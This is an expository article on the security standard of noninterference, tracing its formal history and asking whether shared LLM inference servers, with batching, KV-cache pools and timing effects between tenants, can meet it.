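# Noninterference as a security standard for shared computing, and whether machine-learning inference can meet it

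## What do users share when they use the same AI service?

Noninterference is a computer security standard. A shared computer meets it when nothing one user does changes what another user observes. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982 for machines that many people used at once.

A company that offers a large language model (a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next) over the internet normally runs many customers' requests at the same time on the same graphics processors, or GPUs. For a few hundredths of a second, a patient's letter and a stranger's programming question can be parts of one calculation. Engineers call customers who share a machine tenants, and each tenant should learn nothing about the others' work.

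### Two requests on one server

Suppose a clerk at a clinic pastes a patient's letter into such a service and asks for a summary. A moment later, a programmer in another city asks a short question, and both requests go to the same server. A program called a serving engine handles them. Two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, are open source, so anyone can look up how they process requests.

The server first cuts each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an integer from a fixed list. The letter might come to 3,000 tokens and the question to 40. Both requests then join a queue, the first thing the clerk and the programmer share, and wait there until the engine has memory for them. *Building Open Source Inference Serving Systems* (Mo, 2026), a thesis by one of vLLM's project leads, explains this process.

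From here on, the engine works in cycles called engine steps. In each step, a scheduler picks a group of requests, called a batch, the model runs once over the whole batch, and the engine releases the results. A step typically takes 20 to 50 milliseconds by Mo's figures, and between steps new requests can enter the batch and finished ones leave it. Older systems kept a batch together until every request was finished, so a ten-token reply was held until a 2,000-token one was done. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) examines the code and documentation of the mainstream engines and finds the same cycle in every one. By default, all of them admit requests in order of arrival, and none leaves the GPU idle while a request is waiting.

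Each step has a token limit, which is 2,048 by default for vLLM on the GPU that Sun and Xiao used most. If 40 other customers are in the middle of receiving answers, their requests go first and take one token each, which leaves 2,008. The clerk's letter uses all of those and still has 992 tokens to go, so the programmer's short question has to wait for the next step. If the letter had been 1,900 tokens long, both would have fitted into the first step, and the programmer's answer would have begun one step sooner. The programmer can measure this delay, which depends on the length of a stranger's letter.

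The model first reads the prompt in a phase called prefill. It processes the prompt's tokens together, in one or a few passes, and produces the first token of the answer at the end. In the next phase, called decode, each pass adds one token. Every new token depends on all the tokens before it, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the model.

In each pass, vLLM lays all the texts in the batch end to end as one long "super sequence", according to *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's guide to the engine's code as of August 2025. Position numbers, and masks that mark which tokens may draw on which, keep the clerk's letter out of the programmer's answer. The model processes both texts with the same copy of its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. The weights never change while the service runs, so they carry nothing from one tenant to another. The other things the two tenants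 share do change with use.

Memory is the most important of these. To choose the next token, the model compares the latest token with every earlier one in the same text, an operation called attention. This requires two sets of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, at every layer of the model. The engine stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step, and the cache can get large. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses the example of Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta with 40 layers and 40 attention heads in each layer. For each token, each head stores 128 two-byte numbers for the key and another 128 for the value. That adds up to about 0.8 megabytes per token, or 6.7 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens, compared with 26 gigabytes for the model's weights. Later designs need less memory per token.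 According to the figures in *BOOST* (2026), DeepSeek R1 needs about 1 gigabyte per user for a text of some 32,000 tokens, compared with 670 gigabytes for its weights.

vLLM puts the weights in GPU memory, sets aside some working space that every step overwrites, and turns all the rest into a pool of small blocks for the KV cache. A block holds 16 tokens. The letter therefore takes 188 blocks and the question three, all from the same pool, and a block that now holds part of the letter may have held someone else's text a second earlier. When a request ends, its blocks go back. Their contents stay in place until the engine needs the room, and meanwhile a new request that opens with the same text can reuse them, a shortcut through which Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *I Know What You Asked*, recovered other users' prompts. If the pool runs dry, the engine interrupts a request, usually the one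 it admitted last, and may throw away its cache and compute it again later. One tenant's long document can thus suspend another tenant's half-finished answer.

Users also share the chip that runs the model. A GPU consists of many small processors called streaming multiprocessors, 132 of them on Nvidia's H100, with fast memory alongside. It carries out each operation of the model as a kernel, a routine that can consist of thousands of blocks of threads, and assigns these blocks to whichever multiprocessors have room. Because a kernel works on the whole batch, the clerk's and the programmer's numbers pass through the same multiprocessors and the same connections to memory, under the same clock. The clock speed also depends on recent use. Sun and Xiao note that a GPU can run faster for a while after an idle spell, which shortens the steps. Large models span several GPUs, so their users also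 share the links between the chips.

At the end of each step, the engine turns the new tokens into text and sends each user the text for their request. Each answer continues until it reaches its length limit or the model produces an end marker.

### Why providers mix their customers' work

The reason is cost, and most of it comes from decode. In prefill, hundreds or thousands of tokens use each weight that the chip fetches from memory, so arithmetic limits the speed. In decode, a request processed alone has only one token per step, but the chip must still fetch all the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts single-token decode at one or two arithmetic operations per byte fetched, a small fraction of what the hardware can do. Nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused unless it also uses each fetched weight for other requests.

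A small calculation gives the size of the effect. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes, and a GPU has to read all of it to produce one token, as *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) points out. Nvidia's Rubin generation of GPUs has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads about 20 terabytes per second. Allow 1 gigabyte of KV cache for each request. The shortest possible decode step is then the amount to read divided by the reading speed, a formula from How To Scale Your Model:

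step time = (number of requests × KV cache per request + weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

One request takes 141 ÷ 20,000 seconds, or about 7 milliseconds, to produce one token. A hundred requests together take 240 ÷ 20,000 seconds, or 12 milliseconds, to produce a hundred tokens. The GPU time per token falls nearly sixtyfold, from 7 milliseconds to 0.12, and each customer waits only 5 milliseconds longer per token.

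The gain is limited because tenants share the weights but each text needs its own KV cache. The textbook estimates that going from one request at a time to eight multiplies output by only 3.3 for Llama 2 13B, which has a large cache. With a cache one fifth the size, the same change multiplies output by six.

Batches are even larger for the largest models. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture from April 2026, the head of the chip start-up MatX estimates that serving without batches can cost a thousand times as much, and that an efficient batch for a frontier model holds about 2,000 texts. Pope says a new batch starts every 20 milliseconds, full or not. These are an outsider's rules of thumb, not a provider's accounts, but they agree with the arithmetic above. They also show why giving every tenant a private machine is not an easy solution. A company with hundreds of requests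 always in progress could fill its own batches and lose little, but the clerk and the programmer, with one request each, would each have to pay for a whole batch to process a single text.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists knew long before GPUs that shared machines can leak data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program must see the data to do its job, and it may pass them on to its owner. A customer who gets wrong results can complain and show them as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent such a program from transmitting anything to anyone except the customer who called it.

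Lampson listed ways a confined program could leak data to its owner, from the obvious to the obscure. The program could keep the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file, or send a message. It could encode them in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could also use file locks. If the system refuses to let one program write a file while another is reading it, the confined program can open a file or leave it closed, and the owner learns one bit by trying to write to it. Finally, the program could vary how heavily it uses the machine, while a second program measures the changes in the machine's speed.

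Lampson coined the term covert channel for paths like the last one, which nobody intended for passing information at all. Such a channel is noisy, but the methods of information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the effect on the system is not zero, though the message may take a long time. This is why noninterference requires a tenant's observations to be *exactly* the same.

Lampson proposed letting the customer specify in advance everything the program contributes to the bill and the system load. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or making unneeded disk reads. Lampson conceded that this could be very inefficient, and that a customer willing to accept some leakage could settle for a limit on its rate. The remedy also requires knowing all the channels, and Lampson doubted that anyone could list them rigorously for even a moderately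 complex system. Noninterference doesn't require a list because it is defined by what the observer sees, whichever channel the information comes through.

In Lampson's story the program leaks on purpose. Security writers now reserve the term covert channel for that situation, in which two cooperating parties use an unintended effect to communicate against the rules. A side channel has no willing sender. For example, the clerk only asks for a summary, and the programmer works out the length of the clerk's letter from a delay. Suppose instead that malicious software on the clinic's computer cannot reach the internet but can still query the model. It could spell out a patient's record to an accomplice with another account by sending a sequence of long and short requests, which would make the same queue a covert channel. Covert channels are harder to prevent because the sender can pick the requests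 with the largest effect and repeat them as often as necessary. A service has neither kind of channel if nothing one tenant does alters what another observes.

### Who the observer is

The observer here is another customer. Wu and colleagues give their attacker the powers of an ordinary user, who has no control over the server but knows how the engine works by default. Sun and Xiao allow the observer a few ordinary accounts within the provider's rate limits. They list what it can see: the content of the answers to its own requests, when each piece arrives, the usage figures, any error codes and headers, and the bill. Together these make up the tenant's view. The observer may choose its requests carefully and send many of them. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single task for an AI agent can set off dozens of calls to a model, so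 a large number of requests need not look odd.

Noninterference between tenants concerns only what reaches the programmer through the programmer's own account. It does not cover an eavesdropper on the network, who may guess at the content of the clerk's encrypted traffic from the size and timing of the packets. The eavesdropper would see those packets even if the clinic had the whole server to itself.

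The clerk's request can alter that view in three ways. First, it can change the size of the batch, which can affect the order in which the GPU adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Different rounding occasionally leads to a different word. Second, the request can change what is in memory, and a mistake in the engine's bookkeeping could then put part of the letter into the programmer's answer. Third, it can change the timing, as it did when the last 992 tokens of the letter delayed the answer by a step.

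## What does noninterference require?

### The 1982 definition

Early definitions of computer security mostly listed who may read and who may write which files. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) instead defines security by what users see. Each policy is a set of statements that what one group of users does with certain commands has no effect on what another group sees. The policy does not specify how the system achieves this. To check a system, one builds a model of it and proves that the statements hold for the model.

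The model is a state machine, an idealised computer that is always in exactly one of its states and changes state only when a user gives a command. Apart from the state in which it starts, two functions describe its behaviour completely:

do(s, u, c) = the next state, if user u gives command c in state s

out(s, u) = what user u sees in state s

Neither function involves chance, so the starting state and the sequence of commands determine everything that happens. Goguen and Meseguer assume that "out" covers all the information the system gives a user. For the programmer on the shared AI server, that includes the timing and the bill. If the formal model of the system omits the bill, a proof about the model does not rule out leaks through the bill.

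Let w be any sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it, and let seen(w) be what the programmer sees once the machine has carried out w. A function called purge deletes the clerk's commands from a sequence and leaves the others in their order. The clerk does not interfere with the programmer if

seen(w) = seen(purge(w)), for every sequence w.

The equation covers any change in the clerk's behaviour, even though it mentions only deletion. If two sequences differ only in what the clerk does, purging turns both into the same sequence, so the programmer must see the same thing after either. The programmer therefore cannot tell whether the clerk sent a patient's letter, a recipe or nothing at all, or even whether the clerk is there.

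Noninterference restricts influence in one direction. In a military system, users with access to secrets must not affect what the public sees, while the reverse is usually harmless. Tenants who share a server need a stronger guarantee, which Goguen and Meseguer call isolation, where no information flows into or out of any tenant's group of users. *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) describes isolation more concretely, as each user of the shared machine seeing only what a machine dedicated to that user could have provided.

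A policy can also apply to specific commands. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, the commands that change other people's permissions may have an effect only when the security officer uses them.

### A machine that passes and one that fails

Suppose a disk has room for two files, one for the clerk and one for the programmer. The machine's state records which of them have a file, so there are four possible states. The disk starts empty. Each user can "save", which creates their file if there isn't one yet, or "delete", which removes it. Each user sees "file" or "no file", depending on whether their own file exists.

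This machine meets the standard. The programmer sees "file" exactly when the programmer's own last command was "save". Deleting the clerk's commands from the sequence does not change the programmer's last command, so it cannot change what the programmer sees. The same argument applies to the clerk, so the two are isolated from each other.

In a modified version of this system, the disk has room for only one file, and "save" works only if the disk is empty. Everything else is the same.

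| Commands, in order | Programmer sees (a place each) | Programmer sees (one shared place) |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk saves, programmer saves | file | no file |
| Programmer saves | file | file |

Purging the clerk's commands from the upper sequence gives the lower one. If the clerk and the programmer each have their own place on the disk, the programmer sees the same output in both cases. If they share one place, the programmer's outputs differ, so the clerk interferes with the programmer, and the machine fails the standard on this one pair of sequences. The programmer learns only that the clerk's file exists, not what it contains, but the definition makes no exception for small leaks. vLLM's pool of memory blocks is like this shared disk on a larger scale, since a request has to wait when no block is free.

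### Why rules for reading and writing are not enough

The best-known list of read and write rules is the Bell–LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the Mitre Corporation in the 1970s. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates it precisely. Every user has a clearance and every file a classification, on a scale such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Under the simple security property, users may read only files classified no higher than their clearance. Under the star property, an untrusted user may not write to a file classified below the level at which that user is working. Without this rule, a malicious program running on a general's behalf could copy a secret into a public file.

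Both rules can hold while information leaks. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere 1984), a bulletin for the developers of the Multics operating system, gives the classic case. A process with a high clearance either takes the last free record on a shared disk or leaves it free. A process with a low clearance then asks for a record on the same disk, and either gets one or learns that the disk is full. The low process has read no secret file, and the high process has written only to files at its own level. One bit has still passed from high to low, and the two processes can repeat this as often as they like. The one-place disk above leaks the same way if the clerk has the high clearance and the programmer the low one.

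The rules miss this leak because they apply to files, and the number of free records is not a file. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) shows that the Bell–LaPadula rules guarantee noninterference if the machine's behaviour depends only on things the rules cover. In particular, what a command shows a user may depend only on labelled objects that the user is allowed to read. A "disk full" error depends on the count of free records, which has no label. Labelling the count would make the violation obvious, because the high process changes the count and the low process reads it.

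Full disks are one source of such errors, and file names are another. UT Austin's lecture slides *Covert Channels I* describe a small system in which a "create" command does nothing if a file of that name already exists anywhere. A high process can therefore send a bit by taking a name or leaving it free. According to UT Austin's *Covert Channels*, students who build a channel in a simple system of this type can send all of *Moby Dick* in a few seconds.

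Loepere repairs the disk leak by giving each process a fixed share, with the shares adding up to no more than the disk holds. This turns the one-place disk back into the two-place disk, but a user who runs out of space can no longer use what another leaves free. Some leaks are harder to repair because other software relies on the behaviour that causes them. Unix does not allow a directory that still contains files to be deleted, so a low user who tries to delete a more highly classified directory can find out whether it is empty. Gligor (1993) points out in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a US government handbook, that Multics avoids this leak by allowing the deletion, but that existing Unix programs may depend on the deletion failing.

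Developers of the time did not try to remove every leak. The Multics developers were aiming for a US government rating called B2. By Loepere's account, they had to close or slow down any channel faster than 100 bits per second, but did not have to act on channels below 1 bit per second. A channel just under 1 bit per second can still carry more than 10 kilobytes a day, or several pages of text.

Bell–LaPadula is stricter than noninterference in one respect. Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* notes that noninterference lets a low user copy one secret file into another. The copy changes nothing the low user can see, so no secret reaches that user. Bell–LaPadula forbids the copying because it involves reading a secret file.

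### How to prove it

The definition covers every possible sequence of commands, and there are infinitely many. Even the small disk has four possible steps at any moment (two users with two commands each), which gives over a million sequences of length ten. No one can test them all, and a leak might appear only after a longer sequence than anyone tried. *Unwinding and Inference Control* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1984) therefore introduced a method called unwinding, which replaces the condition on whole sequences with conditions on single commands.

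Rushby's 1992 version begins by deciding which states look the same to the programmer. Write s ~ t if states s and t do. The relation has to behave like sameness: every state looks the same as itself, and if s looks the same as t and t the same as r, then s looks the same as r. Write out(s) for what the programmer sees in state s, and step(s, a) for the state that follows s when some user gives command a. Three conditions must hold:

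- Output consistency: if s ~ t, then out(s) = out(t). States that look the same give the programmer the same output.
- Step consistency: if s ~ t, then step(s, a) ~ step(t, a) for every command a. States that look the same still do so after the same command.
- Local respect: if a is one of the clerk's commands, then s ~ step(s, a). The clerk's commands never lead to a state that looks different to the programmer.

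To see why these conditions are enough, suppose two copies of the machine start in the same state, and one runs the full sequence w while the other runs purge(w). When w contains a command from the clerk, only the first copy runs it, and by local respect the two copies still look the same to the programmer. When the programmer gives a command, both copies run it, and by step consistency they again look the same to the programmer. The copies therefore look the same to the programmer after a sequence of any length, so by output consistency the programmer sees the same output from both.

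For the disk with two places, two states look the same to the programmer if the programmer has a file in both or in neither. Output consistency holds because that is all the programmer sees. Local respect holds because the clerk's commands affect only the clerk's place. Step consistency holds because the programmer's "save" always leaves a file there and "delete" always leaves none, whatever the clerk has stored, and the clerk's commands don't change the programmer's place. Checking these three conditions covers all of the infinitely many possible command sequences.

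The proof fails for the disk with one place. The clerk's "save" takes the disk from empty to holding the clerk's file, so by local respect these two states must look the same to the programmer. If the programmer then saves in each state, the empty disk gains the programmer's file and the full disk stays as it was. By step consistency the two results must also look the same to the programmer, but the programmer sees "file" in one and "no file" in the other, which violates output consistency. This argument applies to any relation with the required properties, so choosing a different relation would not help.

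A failed proof attempt might only mean that someone chose the wrong relation. Rushby showed that a suitable relation always exists if the system is secure. It treats two states as the same for a user if no further sequence of commands could show that user a difference. Finding a usable description of this relation for a large system can still be hard. *The Generic Unwinding Theorem for CSP Noninterference Security* (Noce, 2026) extends the method to systems described in CSP, a mathematical notation for communicating processes.

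### Flow through a trusted intermediary

Some systems have to let information through, but only by certain routes. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. One side, called Red, receives messages in plain text, and the other, called Black, sends them out. The body of a message must pass through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a separate bypass because the network has to read it to deliver the message. Red may affect the encryption unit and the bypass, and these may affect Black, but Red may not affect Black directly. Such a policy is intransitive, meaning that permission to pass information from A to B and from B to C does not imply permission to pass it directly from A to C.

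Goguen and Meseguer hoped that their 1982 definition would cover such policies, but it is too strict for them. Purging Red's commands removes the messages, which leaves Black with nothing to send, so any device that worked correctly would fail the test.

Later in the 1980s Thomas Haigh and William Young found a better rule, which Rushby adopted. It deletes a command only if the command had no permitted route to the observer. The rule works backwards through the sequence with a list of users that at first contains only the observer. If a command comes from a user who may directly affect someone on the list, the rule keeps the command and adds that user to the list. Otherwise it deletes the command. Suppose Red submits a message, the encryption unit processes it, and Black then transmits. The rule keeps Red's command. If Black instead transmits with nothing in between, the rule deletes Red's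 command, and Black's output must be the same as if Red had done nothing.

The unwinding conditions need only one change. Step consistency now applies only to states that look the same both to the observer and to the user who gives the command. Rushby illustrates this with four users and three memory registers. Two users each set their own register, a third adds the two numbers and stores the sum in the last register, and a fourth may see only that sum. The sum depends on numbers the fourth user cannot see, which would break ordinary step consistency. The weaker condition allows this because the third user can see both numbers and has permission to pass on the result. It still rejects a variant in which the fourth user adds the two hidden registers directly.

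In *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, van der Meyden (2012) argues that this definition is not strict enough because it accepts some systems that leak. Suppose two departments may each pass information to the public only through their own press officer. Both departments act, then both officers act. The backward procedure keeps all four commands whichever department acted first, so the definition allows the system to reveal this order to the public, even though neither officer knew it. Van der Meyden proposes a stricter definition that fits Rushby's unwinding conditions better.

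Tenants of an AI service don't need this machinery as long as no tenant has a permitted route to another. It would become relevant if, for example, the provider published the total number of requests each hour. The provider would then be an intermediary between the clerk and the programmer, and the policy would have to allow for that.

### Why a single run cannot reveal a violation

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that, under noninterference, whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another run, the one without the clerk's commands. Access rules, by contrast, can be audited from the log of a single run by checking whether the user had the necessary right for each operation. A single forbidden operation proves a violation.

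Suppose the disk's log shows that the clerk saved, the programmer saved, and the programmer then saw "no file". On the disk with one shared place, this is a leak. But a broken disk on which the programmer's "save" never works would produce the same log and leak nothing, because the programmer would see "no file" whatever the clerk did. The log alone therefore can't show whether a disk leaks. Noninterference is a requirement on the set of all a system's possible runs taken together, and Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty.

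The programmer cannot tell from an answer whether the clerk's request affected it, and the provider cannot tell from its logs. A tester has to run the system at least twice, with the same commands from the programmer and different ones from the clerk, and compare what the programmer sees. On a deterministic system, one difference proves a violation. However many pairs of runs match, an untried pair might still differ, so only a proof can establish that the system meets the standard.

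### Integrity as well as secrecy

The noninterference equation protects what a user receives as well as keeping secrets, although people usually discuss it in terms of secrecy. Goguen and Meseguer's first example concerns the commands that create, change or delete a certain file. If those commands do not interfere with a user, nothing anyone does with them can alter what the user reads from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, the user will always be told that it does not exist.

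Gligor's handbook shows why this matters with the example of a program that prints payees' names on signed cheques. Only trusted staff may give the program instructions, but it may contain malicious code. If that code can receive signals from an untrusted user through a covert channel, that user can get cheques printed. The damage comes from information flowing into the program, even though no secret has leaked. For the programmer on the AI server, noninterference likewise means that the answer reveals nothing about the clerk's letter and that the letter cannot change the answer.

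Noninterference does not require answers to be correct, so a machine that gives every user the same wrong answer meets the standard. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside the problems of checking that users are who they say they are, coping with faults, and stopping people from working out secrets by combining facts they are allowed to know.

### Systems that can behave in more than one way

As it stands, the 1982 equation makes sense only if the same commands always produce the same outputs. Many real systems are nondeterministic, meaning that the same commands can produce different outputs. They may draw random numbers, or the result may depend on which of two processors finishes first. The programmer might then see different outputs in two runs even if the clerk was absent from both.

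David Sutherland proposed a replacement called nondeducibility, which is based on what the programmer could work out. In Purdue University's account, each possible run of the system is a possible world. Before observing anything, the programmer cannot exclude any of them. Each observation excludes the worlds in which the programmer would have seen something else. The system is secure if, whatever the programmer observes, the remaining worlds include every input the clerk could have given.

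McLean objected in *Security Models and Information Flow* that this condition describes information sharing. The condition is symmetric. If the programmer's view is compatible with every input by the clerk, then the clerk's input is compatible with every view the programmer could have. The condition therefore cannot express which way information flows.

In 1990 Todd Wittbold and Dale Johnson found a more damaging problem, a system that satisfies nondeducibility and still transmits messages perfectly. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, write it as a loop of four steps:

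1. The system picks a bit x, 0 or 1, in a way nobody can predict.
2. It shows x to the clerk's side.
3. It accepts a bit y from the clerk's side.
4. It shows the programmer 0 if x and y are equal, and 1 if they differ.

The programmer can't deduce y, because a 1 on the screen could mean that x was 0 and y was 1, or that x was 1 and y was 0. A one-time pad, a random key used only once, hides a message in the same way.

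But suppose malicious software on the clinic's computer is used to send the programmer a message. The software reads x before it enters y. To send a 1, it enters the opposite of x, so the two bits differ and the programmer sees a 1. To send a 0, it repeats x. Each round delivers one bit without error, yet y remains as secret as before. The software encodes the message in how it chooses its inputs, so the message itself is never an input.

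Wittbold and Johnson concluded that a definition has to protect the user's strategy, the rule by which a user picks each input based on what the system has shown so far. Their condition, nondeducibility on strategies, requires that anything the programmer might see be possible under every strategy the clerk's side could follow. The loop fails this condition because the programmer never sees a 0 under the strategy for sending a 1, so a 0 on the screen rules that strategy out. Deterministic programs do not need this refinement. Clark and Hunt proved in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that, for such programs, it is enough to treat each user's inputs as a stream fixed in advance.

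Definitions based on what is possible have another weakness, which is that a program can leak secrets even if it follows a design that meets them. Clarkson and Schneider describe a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. An observer can deduce nothing about the secret under this specification, since either output is possible whatever the secret is. But a programmer may build the system to output the secret every time, which follows the specification and reveals the bit. Something similar could happen if a serving engine's design left the order of waiting requests open and the code sorted them by the length of other tenants' prompts. These definitions also do not account for how likely each output is. A system that outputs the secret bit 99 times in 100 and the opposite bit otherwise would pass, which is why later versions compare probabilities.

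### When two secure parts make an insecure whole

Engineers cannot always prove a large system secure by proving each of its parts secure. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that, in nondeterministic systems, two parts can each satisfy a reasonable definition of security but violate it when connected.

Wittbold and Johnson's loop provides a simple example. One part is the loop, and the other is a small device that only the clerk's side can use. The device carries out the malicious strategy in hardware: it accepts a secret bit z from the clerk, reads x from the loop, and returns z if x is 0 or the opposite of z if x is 1. The loop on its own satisfies nondeducibility, and the device on its own is clearly secure because the programmer has no connection to it. When the two are connected, the programmer sees z in every round.

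The example depends on feedback, since the loop sends x to the device and gets back a reply that depends on x. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved a conjecture by McCullough that composing parts preserves noninterference if there is no feedback. They also gave a method of connecting parts that preserves noninterference even with feedback. Another solution is to place a stronger requirement on each part. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) defined such a requirement, called restrictiveness, and proved that connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system.

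Deterministic parts that run in step are easier to combine. If each part meets the 1982 definition, the outputs it sends towards the programmer depend only on inputs from the programmer's side. Connecting those outputs to the programmer-side inputs of other parts therefore never brings in information from the clerk, even if the connections form a loop. A serving engine contains such loops. The scheduler chooses the batch, the batch determines which requests finish in that step, and the finished requests free the memory that the scheduler allocates next. Separate proofs for the scheduler, the cache and the GPU routines would therefore combine into a proof for the whole engine only if the parts were deterministic and ran in step, or if each proof established a property, such as restrictiveness, that still holds when parts are connected in a loop.

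## How does it differ from isolation that is only statistical?

### Noninterference with chance and clocks

A language model can return two different answers to the same question, even on a machine with no other users. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the engine normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Response times also vary from run to run. The 1982 definition assumes a deterministic machine, so it does not fit such a service.

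James Gray proposed a definition for random systems in 1991, and Gray (1992) worked out the probability theory behind it. Gray and Syverson (1998), in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, restate it. Probabilistic noninterference requires everything the programmer might observe to have the same probability whatever the clerk does. Let c and c′ be any two strategies for the clerk, p any strategy for the programmer, and E any set of views, such as "the answer begins with yes and arrives within 300 milliseconds". Then

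Pr[view(c, p) is in E] = Pr[view(c′, p) is in E], for every c, c′, p and E.

If the model answers "yes" 70% of the time when the programmer is alone on the machine, it must still answer "yes" exactly 70% of the time while the clerk is sending a long letter. A change to 69.9% would violate the standard.

The definition uses strategies instead of fixed inputs because of systems like Wittbold and Johnson's loop, where malicious software sees the random bit before choosing its input. The probabilities of what the programmer sees depend on the clerk's strategy, so the loop does not meet the definition. A similar box that keeps its random bit hidden does meet it, because the programmer sees 0 half the time whatever the clerk enters.

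The hidden bit also shows that the condition restricts probabilities, not individual outputs. In any single run of that box, changing the clerk's input would change what the programmer sees. If all the random choices come from a seed, a number that fixes them in advance, a provider can set a stricter requirement that the programmer's output for any given seed stays the same whatever the clerk does. This is easier to test, because a single difference in that output between two runs with the same seed proves a violation. Without a fixed seed, a tester has to estimate probabilities from many runs.

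Gray and Syverson did not need a separate rule for timing. They divide time into ticks of the best clock the two sides share, and every channel has an output at every tick, even if that output is "nothing new". An answer that arrives one tick late therefore changes the sequence of outputs.

They also show that it is enough to check one tick at a time. Given what the programmer's side has sent and received so far, the probabilities for its next output must not depend on the clerk. If this holds at every tick, the probability of any longer sequence is a product of the same factors whatever the clerk does. The programmer's side of a secure system could therefore always work out the odds of its next output before receiving it. The system can still be useful, because "the programmer's side" includes everyone at that security level and all they have entered, so one of them can learn something from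 another.

This standard assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Gray and Syverson concede that it "does not apply to real systems", which they consider too complex to be both ideally secure and useful enough. They defend it as a way to find out what is possible.

### Keeping unreadable documents out of a model's answers

Machine-learning researchers have adopted definitions of this form for a problem unrelated to GPU sharing. Suppose a company trains a writing assistant on all its documents, but each employee is allowed to read only some of them. The assistant might then complete an employee's sentence with details of a project that employee is not supposed to know about.

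Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, describe such an assistant as a random function f(x, D, U). It takes a question x, a collection of documents D, and the group of users U who will see the answer. Let D(U) be the documents that everyone in the group may read. The assistant satisfies noninterference if, for any question x, any set of answers S, and any two collections D and D′ with D(U) = D′(U),

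Pr[f(x, D, U) is in S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) is in S].

The company could thus replace every document the group may not read, and the probabilities of all possible answers would stay the same.

A single model trained on everything fails this test because each document can affect the weights. A model trained only on public text passes but contains no information about the company. Separate models for each group also pass, but training them becomes impractical with many users. Wutschitz and colleagues got the best results within the strict standard from retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents when it receives a question. It searches only documents that the whole group may read.

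*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to train on restricted data and still meet the noninterference standard. The method divides the data into domains, such as separate code repositories, and trains a small add-on, called an expert, for each. For each query, the system activates only experts whose domains the user may access. The component that selects the experts must also meet the standard. If it had learned from all the domains, its choice among the permitted experts could reveal something about the forbidden ones. Compared with a model trained only on public data, this design improved a standard measure of prediction quality by 38% on text and by 44 to 62% on code, and took at most 1.9% longer to run.

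Tiwari and colleagues use a definition that covers both an answer's wording and when it ends. Neither group's definition covers how many milliseconds an answer takes or what other people are asking at the time. An assistant could meet both definitions even if a stranger's request on the same server delays its answers.

### The condition for an inference service

For an inference service, Gray's condition applies to a tenant's whole view, including the bill and the text and timing of the answers. The service meets the standard if the probability distribution of that view is the same whatever the clerk does, even if the clerk does nothing. This has to hold for every strategy the programmer might follow and for any activity by other tenants.

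Comparing the replies to the programmer one at a time would miss some leaks. Suppose two replies are each equally likely to be early or late. Their timings are independent when the clerk is away, but always match when the clerk is active. Each reply is early half the time in both cases, so neither reveals anything on its own. But a programmer who gets one early reply and one late reply knows that the clerk is away.

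Sun and Xiao give a precise condition of this type for the KV cache by comparing two worlds. In one, the clerk's account uses certain texts that other accounts also use. In the other, fresh random tokens of the same length replace those texts, so nobody else's request can match them. A service is secure up to a chosen limit if the distributions of the observers' views in the two worlds differ by no more than that limit. The observers may hold several accounts but have a fixed budget of requests and tokens. A limit above zero needs such a budget because more requests can reveal more. With a limit of zero, the two distributions are identical for as many requests as the budget allows.

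The comparison covers all possible patterns of traffic, including no traffic from other users. Sun and Xiao justify this by noting that real services have quiet periods and that an attacker can wait for one.

Sun and Xiao's condition is narrower than noninterference, even with a limit of zero. The clerk's letter has the same length in both worlds, so a service may reveal that length and still pass. They also assume that the clerk's output lengths are fixed and that the clerk's later requests do not depend on what the answers say. Under these assumptions, they note, a cache salted separately for each account leaks nothing. But a long letter can still push the programmer's question into the next engine step, so a server with a salted cache can meet their condition exactly and still violate noninterference.

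### Guarantees that allow a small effect

Isolation is statistical if it guarantees only that one tenant's effect on what another can observe is small or has not been detected, not that there is no effect. Such guarantees take several forms, which permit quite different things.

One form is a limit on total variation distance, which is the measure Sun and Xiao use. Let P and Q be the distributions of the programmer's view with and without the clerk. Then

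TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(E) − Q(E)| over all sets of views E.

Suppose the programmer has to say whether the clerk is active. The programmer's advantage is the probability of saying "yes" when the clerk is active minus the probability of saying "yes" when the clerk is not. Always saying "yes" gives an advantage of zero, and so does flipping a coin. The best possible advantage equals the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, state the same limit in terms of errors: the rates of false alarms and missed detections must add up to at least 1 − TV(P, Q).

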